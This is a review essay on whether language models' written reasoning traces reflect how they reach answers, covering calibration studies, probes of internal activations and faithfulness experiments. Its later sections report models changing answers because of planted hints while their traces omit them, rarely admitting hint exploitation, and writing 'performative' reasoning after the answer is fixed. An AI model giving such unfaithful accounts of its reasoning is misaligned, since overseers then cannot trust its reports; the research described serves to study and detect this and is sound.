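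*PNAS* published three critical letters in 2026. Marin Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave in correlated ways without sharing a mechanism. Yueqing Hu, also the first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, suggested that the traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model continue but doesn't describe its computation. Ivan Vankov and colleagues raised the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found almost no change in accuracy on five of six tasks. They also found long traces for questions as trivial as 2 + 2. In their replies, de Varda and colleagues defended the match as a finding about how effort rises with difficulty, and didn't claim that people and models follow the same steps.

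That narrower claim is easier to defend. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out that systems that differ internally can still allocate effort similarly if each has adapted to the task's structure. A difficult problem may have more parts, for example, and so require more effort from both.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Hu and Wang repeated the comparison on two GPT-OSS models and six of the tasks. Within tasks, the correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and all were statistically significant. They also examined what made the arithmetic harder, such as carrying. Carrying slowed people down significantly when problems were written in digits but not in words. The larger model's traces showed the same pattern, and the smaller model's showed it less clearly. Wordiness alone explains this pattern less easily than it explains the overall correlation.

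Their headline result is less informative. The match stayed the same at low, medium and high effort settings, and they take this as a sign that training has fixed how the model allocates effort. But the setting changed the length of the traces only slightly, and hardly at all on arithmetic, so one can't learn much from the unchanged correlation.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to abductive reasoning, which means choosing the hypothesis that best explains something. Question length could account for a match between human response times and trace lengths, because a longer question takes people longer to read and might also prompt a longer trace. Question length and response time had a correlation of 0.67, so the analysis removed the effect of question length before comparing times and traces. For GPT-OSS-120B,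 the match remained highly significant.

The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes one exception, an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. A person would find the combined task harder because it has an extra step.

Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reanalysed the *PNAS* data by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and found a difference that these correlations don't show. On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The fastest quarter of the failed human attempts had a median of only 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter, which suggests that some people gave up early. The models' failed attempts were longer than their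 successful ones. Their failed traces also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length.

People and models can agree about which puzzles are hard and still respond differently when they get stuck. This finding is limited because each model attempted each puzzle only once. The analysis therefore compares models that solved a puzzle with other models that failed it, and it can't show what one model would do on a second try. On a task about relations between things, the direction of the effect for models depended on how Han-yu Wang set up the analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors. All the models he examined date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may stop sooner.

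### What the traces contain

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a typical order of stages in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The model first restates the problem and the goal, then breaks the problem down and reaches a first answer. It rechecks that answer or tries another approach, one or more times, before settling on a final answer. If asked whether 221 is prime, it might restate the question, find 13 × 17, write "wait, let me double-check", multiply the factors again and then answer "composite".

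A careful student might also work in this order, but perhaps not for as long. DeepSeek-R1 often checks its work several times after reaching the correct answer. Checking 13 × 17 once is good practice, but a third check adds almost nothing unless there was reason to doubt the first two.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, from November 2025, is the most direct successor to Newell and Simon's method. According to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, the study compared 171,485 traces from 17 models with 54 transcripts of people thinking aloud, on tasks from mathematics to medical dilemmas. It labelled each record for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting a goal, noticing uncertainty, checking progress or organising information as a tree. People more often nested one line of thought inside another and monitored their own progress, while models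 tended to go straight from one step to the next. The difference was largest on problems without a clear-cut solution.

This goes further than token counts because it concerns how the steps are organised. But 54 transcripts are few for so many kinds of task. The labels also depend on the words in the record. If a model writes "hmm, I'm not sure", a reader may label that as noticing uncertainty, although the phrase could equally be a stylistic habit picked up in training. A person may also monitor progress without mentioning it.

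The form of a reasoning trace can be misleading. Hu and Wang describe earlier work by Hu and others on small models trained to copy the traces of larger reasoning models. The small models learned to reproduce the long, step-by-step style but not to distribute their effort in the same way, and the correlation between trace length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

### How well people report their own reasoning

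All these comparisons use human records as the standard, and people's accounts of their own thinking are not always accurate. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often misreport why they acted as they did. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers gave reasons such as the knit or the sheerness. None mentioned the position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

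Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by picking a cause that sounds plausible, much as an onlooker would, without looking inward at all. In the terms used for machine traces, this is an explanation written afterwards. The stocking experiment is a slightly unfair test, though, because the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers, and each shopper had chosen once.

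Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the same Simon who had matched transcripts with programs, replied in 1980 that such results don't discredit thinking aloud. They distinguished between saying what is currently in one's mind and explaining why one did something. Someone who mutters "carry the one" while adding is voicing a thought they are having anyway, whereas someone asked why they chose a pair of stockings has to reconstruct or guess a cause, and may never have had the relevant information in mind. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended asking people to talk during the task but not to explain themselves. This is sensible, but even a sincere speaker leaves out steps that happen too fast to notice or aren't in words.

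Much human reasoning may not happen in words. Kean and colleagues (2026) scanned healthy adults while they solved logic problems and found that the brain's language network was not engaged. Patients with severe aphasia, who had lost much of their language through brain damage, did as well as ever on logic tasks. A spoken transcript of such reasoning would then be a translation of nonverbal thought into words. De Varda made a similar suggestion about models, telling MIT News that their traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, so the computation probably takes place in some non-linguistic form.

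Like thinking aloud, a model's trace is produced before the answer, not in reply to a later "why?". This similarity isn't enough for Ericsson and Simon's defence of thinking aloud to apply to traces, because they relied on a theory of human short-term memory in which the words express thoughts the speaker already has in mind. Nobody has shown that a model's words express its internal activations in the same way.

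The human evidence limits what one can infer from an inaccurate trace. Suppose a woman can tell within seconds of a phone call that her sister is upset. She attributes this to her sister's choice of words, but recordings show that she responds to the pitch of the voice and would have noticed just as quickly in a language she doesn't speak. Although she has misreported her grounds, most people would still say that she knew her sister was upset. A reliabilist would agree, because her way of telling is usually right. Anyone who accepts this can't hold that a false account of one's grounds always rules out knowledge, whether the account comes from a person or a model.

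A philosopher who requires a knower to have reasons may say that the woman has only a dependable hunch. That position is consistent, but it rules out much of what people ordinarily claim to know, as well as what a program might know. The case also gives no positive reason to credit a model with knowledge. The woman's claim rests on her record of being right about her sister, and a model whose trace is inaccurate would need comparable support from its answers or its internal states.

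## What answers and internal states show about a language model's knowledge

Anyone can collect a language model's answers, but reading its internal states requires access to the network, which companies often don't give for their best models. Most tests of what models know therefore use only answers. A single right answer may be luck, so researchers also check whether the model still answers correctly when the question is reworded, whether it accepts what its answer implies, and whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

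### Rewording and consequences

A model that answers "no" to "Is 221 prime?" should answer "yes" to "Is 221 composite?". If it gets only the first question right, it may have learned a response to a particular string of words. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, cite several studies in which language models' recall of facts varied substantially with the wording and language of the question.

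A further test is whether the model also answers correctly about what follows from a fact. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France presumably also knows that Paris is in France. The tester has to decide how strict to be, since most people would also fail a test as strict as the one that Fierro and colleagues applied to the platypus.

Both tests detect inconsistency, but they miss consistent mistakes. A model that wrongly called 221 prime however the question was worded, and included it in every list of primes, would do as well as a model that classified it correctly. The tests therefore supplement a check of whether the answers are true.

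### Confidence that matches the record

A model is calibrated if it is right about as often as its confidence implies. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get eight right, but state different levels of confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
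| B | 100% on six, 50% on four | 6 of 6, and 2 of 4 | 0.10 |
| C | 98% on all ten | 8 of 10 | 0.19 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For model A, each right answer contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 1.6, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.16.

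Models A and B are both calibrated, and C is overconfident. But only B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust. A second measure, the AUROC, shows this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Models A and C score 0.5, no better than chance, while B scores 0.875.

Calibration by itself requires very little knowledge. About 99.6% of 100-digit numbers are not prime, so a program that always answered "not prime" with 99.6% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated without reading the numbers.

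In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that three language models were not well calibrated when they answered questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported much better results for larger models. When a model chose among lettered options, the probability it gave to each letter was close to how often that option was right, and the match improved with the model's size. The match got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", so the good calibration depended partly on the format.

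Kadavath and colleagues also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, but their estimates still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the estimates improved when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. This probability rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a useful hint. A model trained this way on trivia could also predict, to some extent, which arithmetic and programming questions it would get right, though its probabilities on them were poorly calibrated.

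Kadavath and colleagues point out that such a model might be estimating how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether it knows the answer. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's, which is modest evidence that they had learned something about themselves as well as about the questions.

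### How well recent models judge themselves

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some asked for things nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser.

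On the unanswerable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence. This suggests they could recognise that they didn't know, though they may partly have been following instructions, since the prompt apparently gave 25 as the level for a random guess. The researchers warn that stated confidence can reflect the wording of the prompt.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resembled model C. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time, and it gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to its actual accuracy. A user who knows Sol's record can read "98%" as "82%", but this doesn't help identify the wrong answers, because nearly all the answers have similar stated confidence.

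The same model's judgment was less uniform on unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told the model to choose problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling and to estimate that chance for each one. They excluded 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model then worked on the problems until 1 September.

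| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model solved 9 of the 87 problems, but would have solved about 54 if its estimates had been accurate. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time. However, its AUROC was 0.714, so it tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved than to those it didn't.

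The gap counts against the model even though it considered only problems that it rated at 50% or above, because a calibrated forecaster's probabilities should match the actual frequencies at every level. The ranking result rests on only nine successes, five of which came from two groups of linked problems that were solved with the same arguments. Still, the model seems to have had some idea of which problems suited it, while greatly overestimating its chances. That is at best a partial form of what Ernest Sosa calls reflective knowledge.

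### Whether models grasp the concept of knowing

A model could judge its own answers well without understanding what "know" means. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests that understanding. It pairs 500 true sentences from ten subjects with slightly altered false versions. For example, QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994, and the false version moves the invention to the UK. The 1,000 sentences yield 13,000 questions across 13 kinds of task. Some tasks ask whether a sentence is true. Others ask what someone believes, or whether "James knows that Mary knows" something implies that it is true. To answer well, a model has to recognize that people can believe a falsehood but can't know one.

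*Nature Machine Intelligence* published an expanded version of the study, covering 24 models, in November 2025. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the main figures. In those figures, "newer" models are GPT-4o (May 2024) and later ones.

| Task | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
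| Accuracy in checking false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging "I believe that ..." when the belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop for "Mary believes that ..." when the belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

In one question, the user says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. GPT-4o replied that it could not determine this. More often, according to Nature Asia, models corrected the user's mistake instead of acknowledging the belief.

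The title of the published paper is stronger than these figures support, at least for the newer models. Those models handled Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones, which would be hard to explain if they couldn't separate belief from fact. Their trouble with the user's own beliefs looks more like a tendency to correct people. Developers have since released several more generations of models. Knowing facts also doesn't require grasping the concept of knowledge, since a toddler can know where her shoes are before she understands what knowing is.

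### How a probe reads a network

To look behind the answers, researchers record a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes a text. They then train a probe, a small classifier that picks out one piece of information from those numbers. A probe for whether an answer is correct takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and pair each question with one right answer and one wrong one.
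2. Feed each pair to the model and save the activations at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers.
3. Find a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.
4. Test the probe on questions about other facts.

The last step matters because a probe could memorise the facts it was trained on. If it also works on new facts, the activations probably contain something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

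Finding information in a model's internal states with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, as Freire and colleagues point out. For example, a computer stores 221 in binary as 11011101, and a simple probe could read from the last digit that the number is odd. But the lookup program for primes never uses this fact when it looks up the label. A probe may also respond to something that accompanies the information it is supposed to detect, such as the style in which people write about well-known places.

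Researchers can answer the first objection by changing the part of the activations that a probe reads and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. If it does, the model was using the information the probe detected, or something closely tied to it.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to test whether models hold more facts than they state. It defines a model's knowledge of a question as how often a right answer scores higher than a plausible wrong one, across all such pairs. The score can come from the model's outputs, as the probability that it would generate the answer or call it true when asked, or from inside the network, through a probe.

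In one question, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The researchers accepted both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" as correct, and pairing each with four wrong candidates gives eight pairs.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
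|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The study tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe ranked answers better than every outside score for every model and every kind of question. Its result was on average 40% higher than that of the best outside score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

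For each question, the researchers also drew 1,000 answers from the model. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. They then added the right answer to the list. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once. The probe had learned from right answers that the models readily gave, but recognising likely outputs can't explain why it favoured answers that never came up.

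These results show that the models' activations contain information that their answers don't show, but "knows" may be too strong for some cases. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked the correct answer first among six candidates but gave it a score of only 0.465, meaning it was slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The comparison also included only a few outside scores. A better way of asking might narrow the gap, and larger models may differ.

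An overconfident model may also contain better information about its reliability than it puts into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from a model's activations, then alters the activations so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. This made the stated confidence considerably better calibrated, though in this experiment it took an outside procedure to connect the internal estimate to what the model said.

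### Whether an answer came from the prompt or from training

One model could answer "Ouagadougou" because the name was in the prompt, and another because it had learned the name in training. Brink and colleagues trained probes to tell these cases apart. They started from Wikipedia passages and used three kinds of prompt to check whether a model could supply a name without seeing the passage. They then gave the model the passage and had it complete a sentence that called for the name. If the model had already shown it could supply the name, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise they left it in, so that the model had to take it from the text.

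A simple probe using the activations at the first word of the answer had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.92 on three small open models. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the wording explains only part of the probe's success.

A probe might have learned only to detect whether the prompt contained a passage. Brink and colleagues tested this by pairing questions that the models could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. When the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage, the probe's score fell to 0.724. A more complex probe, which had done slightly better in the main test, fell to 0.541, about chance.

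This work bears on the generality problem, the reliabilist's difficulty in saying which process produced an answer. The probe's results suggest that recalling an answer and reading it from the prompt are two processes inside the network, not just labels an observer might choose. They also fail differently, since errors rose by up to about 70% when the answer had to come from memory but the model relied on an irrelevant passage, and by only about 30% when the model relied on memory although the passage held the answer. However, the study didn't alter the activations, so the probe could be detecting a by-product of the difference and not the difference itself.

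### What changes when researchers swap a concept

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues altered a language model's internal states. They described a technique for finding concepts that a model could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to say that word, either now or later in the text. They averaged across 1,000 prompts so that the pattern would reflect a general readiness to use the word rather than its role in one sentence. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic.

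Neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, "8", contains the word "spider", but the pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 prompts that depended on an unstated step like this, such a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. The swap also took effect at earlier layers than a direct swap of the two answers did, which makes it less likely that the pattern for "spider" worked only because it already contained a trace of "8".

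The study also supports the worry about probes, because most of what they detected had little independent influence on the answer. The researchers built ordinary probes for the unstated concepts and split each into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The word-pattern part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the word patterns fixed.

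In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the patterns for "Spanish" and "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The pattern for "Spanish" was present in all four tasks, so a probe would have found it each time, but the model relied on it in only two.

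This is close to the test that Broersen's argument about chess requires. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's report about the language and its inferences from the language depended on the same internal state, which is evidence against a complete separation between what a model says and what it does. Writing in Spanish didn't depend on that state. But people can also speak grammatically without consulting any rule they could state, so the result doesn't distinguish models from people in the way Broersen's account would.

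The technique finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token. It can show that "spider" and "legs" are both active, but not how the model relates them. Swaps often failed for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other form. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, models can recall simple facts without using these patterns, so a missing pattern is poor evidence that a model doesn't know something. The main evidence comes from the company that makes the models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

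### Which possible answers count

The answers-only view also counts answers that a program would give if asked, and in the Volvo case those depend on how the question is put. If asked who makes the B58, Gemma would probably answer BMW. If asked whether "Volvo Buses" is right, it would almost certainly answer yes, but it would answer the same about "BMW Group". Only the probe ranks both right answers first. Someone who holds the answers-only view has to decide whether knowledge requires producing the right answer or only recognising it.

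Recognising an answer is often enough to show that a person knows it. A witness who can't recall a street's name, but picks it out of a long list without hesitation, knew it all along. A theorist who judges knowledge only by answers can accept this and count a model's replies to yes-or-no questions. They can also count what the model would say if someone reset it and asked again, as the cryptographers' knowledge extractor does. But suppose the witness shrugs at every name on the list, and only a wrist monitor shows that his pulse quickens at the right one. Anyone who credits him with knowledge on that basis is relying on something other than his answers. The same is true of a model whose right answer only a probe can pick out.

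The process view also has to distinguish information that a system uses from information that is merely present. If presence were enough, the lookup program would know that 221 is odd. The view could reasonably require that the information affect something the system does, though not necessarily its answer to one particular question. Researchers could test this in Gemma by altering the information the probe reads about the bus and then asking other questions, such as which country the manufacturer has its headquarters in. If the reply changed from Sweden to Germany, the model would be using information about Volvo that was missing from its direct answer.

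## Experiments on whether written reasoning produces the answer

A model may have computed its answer before writing the first step of its reasoning trace, so the answer doesn't necessarily depend on the trace, even though the trace comes first. To test whether it does, researchers have planted hints in the question, altered the trace, stopped it early and followed the computation inside the network.

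### Hints that the trace leaves out

The simplest experiments have three steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. If the model switches to B, check whether its trace mentions the professor.

A model might correctly answer that 221 is composite, but switch to "prime" when the question adds that a professor thinks so. Nothing else in the question has changed, so the hint presumably caused the switch. The model's new trace reads, "221 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11, so it is prime." Those divisibility claims are correct, but the trace omits 13, which is a factor of 221, and doesn't mention the professor's opinion.

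Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that features such as a suggested answer influenced models' answers, although the models' explanations never mentioned these features. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In a related experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

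Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions from two standard sets, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures of 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general.

The rates also depend on who or what marks the cases. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and avoid mentioning it in their answers. But final answers are usually short and may omit most of the working, and a keyword search would also count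 a trace that mentions the professor only to disagree.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace omitting the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a few paragraphs cannot describe most of a computation involving billions of numbers. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced these supposedly unfaithful traces with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of the traces did affect the answer.

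They also drew many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Google's gemma-3-4b-it would mention the professor was close to 90%. This is weaker support than it seems, because a user normally sees one trace, and even a 13.4% chance of a mention in each trace would give about a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 (1 − 0.866^16). For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra traces made little difference.

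Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out of a trace doesn't make the rest false. A hint might lead a model to look harder for arguments for B, and the trace could then be an accurate record of those arguments. However, lack of space can't fully explain the omissions, since Chen and colleagues found that traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. The omission is also serious for anyone who wants to know what the answer rests on, because the model would have answered differently without the hint.

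### Cut, altered and swapped traces

Changing the trace is a more direct test. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged four sentences. In one experiment, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

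In another experiment, researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. One problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures to get the correct answer, 7.2%. The altered trace changed 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The question still contained the correct figure, so in this case the model relied on the written step.

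Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the trace helps only by giving the model more time to compute. Giving the model a row of dots of similar length instead of the trace didn't improve accuracy. Rewording the trace made little difference, which counts against the idea that its exact wording carries hidden information the model uses.

On seven of the eight sets, the largest model relied on its traces less than a model with 13 billion parameters did. Lanham and colleagues then asked models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The easier the problem and the larger the model, the more often the answer was the same with and without a trace. This makes sense if a model uses written steps mainly when it can't get the answer without them. All these models are old, though, and current traces can run to many pages.

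Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, changed the traces that a model learns from. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, using traces from a standard search algorithm called A\*. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance still to go. Its execution trace lists each cell as the algorithm adds it to the search or finishes with it, so a program can check every line that a network writes in this format.

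One network was trained on 500,000 mazes with only their solutions. A second was trained on the same mazes and solutions, plus the correct A\* trace for each maze. For a third, each maze and its solution were paired with another maze's trace. The table gives their results on new mazes of the same type.

| Training data | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | No traces |
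| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |

The swapped traces helped as much as the correct ones, although they described other mazes. The gain over the first network must therefore come from something other than the meaning a reader would find in the text. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness. Lanham's rows of dots may have failed to help because that model had never learned to use them.

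The second network's traces were nearly always valid on familiar mazes, but it may have learned the format better than the algorithm. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a similar network on easier mazes and tested it on ones that needed much longer searches. It solved only 16.2% of them, and barely half of those solutions had a valid trace. The validity test is strict, since one illegal step makes a trace invalid.

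These networks were trained only on mazes, and their traces aren't in ordinary language, so the result may not apply to chatbots, although a pretrained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters gave broadly similar results. The experiment compares ways of training a network, so it doesn't test whether the network trained on correct traces uses the traces it writes when it solves a maze. Testing that would require altering its traces while it works, as Lanham and colleagues did with the televisions.

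### When the answer becomes fixed

A third group of experiments measures when a model settles on its answer. The method, called early exit, builds on Lanham's cut traces. Researchers stop the trace after each sentence, add a marker that ends the reasoning, and make the model answer at once. The probability it gives each answer shows which answer it would have output at that point.

The trace and the probabilities in the next table are invented. The question is which of 217, 221, 223 and 247 is prime.

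| Latest sentence in the trace | Probability of 223 | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 0.25 | 221 |
| None of them is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. | 0.25 | 221 |
| 217 is 7 × 31. | 0.32 | 221 |
| 247 is 13 × 19. | 0.42 | 221 |
| 221 is 13 × 17, which leaves 223. | 0.96 | 223 |
| Wait, let me check that 7, 11 and 13 don't divide 223. They don't. | 0.97 | 223 |
| The answer is 223. | 0.98 | 223 |

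The sentence about 221 settles the model's answer, and the two after it barely change the answer's probability. A model that recognised 223 as prime from the start might give it a probability of 0.96 before the first sentence and still write the same trace, so a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found both patterns in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared early exit, a probe that predicted the final answer from the model's activations, and a second language model that read the trace so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, early exit and the probe could often identify the final answer from the beginning, well before the second model could. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

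For one question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. Another question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence in option B, which is right for Python 2, rose to 90%. At step 38 the model noted the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction switched to the correct option at about the same time.

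Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the reader's accuracy rose than the probe's. A figure near zero means that the answer became predictable from the text and from the activations at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier MMLU questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker. They call the early pattern "performative", but the data can be explained without pretence. Training rewards these models mainly for correct answers, so it does little to make them stop writing once they have one.

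*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the answer changed during the trace on only 32% of questions, though the figures vary a great deal between tasks.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 647 |
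| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 555 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 148 |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 847 |

The answer changed about four times out of five on numerical problems, so the paper's title describes those results poorly. It changed nine times out of ten for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at its high effort setting, but even then the model often wrote hundreds more tokens after its answer had stopped changing.

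Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence that raises the model's confidence the most, like the one about 221 in the invented trace. They studied three models on mathematics, logic and science. On 500 mathematics problems, the largest jump in GPT-OSS-20B's confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This model reached the jump after 43–68% of its trace, depending on the task, while Google's gemma-4-26B reached it after 13–23%. Before the jump, models sometimes settled on other answers and then gave them up. These temporary answers often recurred when the model attempted the same problem again, which suggests that they were part of how it worked on the problem rather than random noise.

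Scalena and colleagues kept only the cases where the trace greatly increased the model's confidence, so their study can't show how often models need their traces. They altered numbers before or after the jump in confidence in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the jump and in 95% if they came after. When they altered half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

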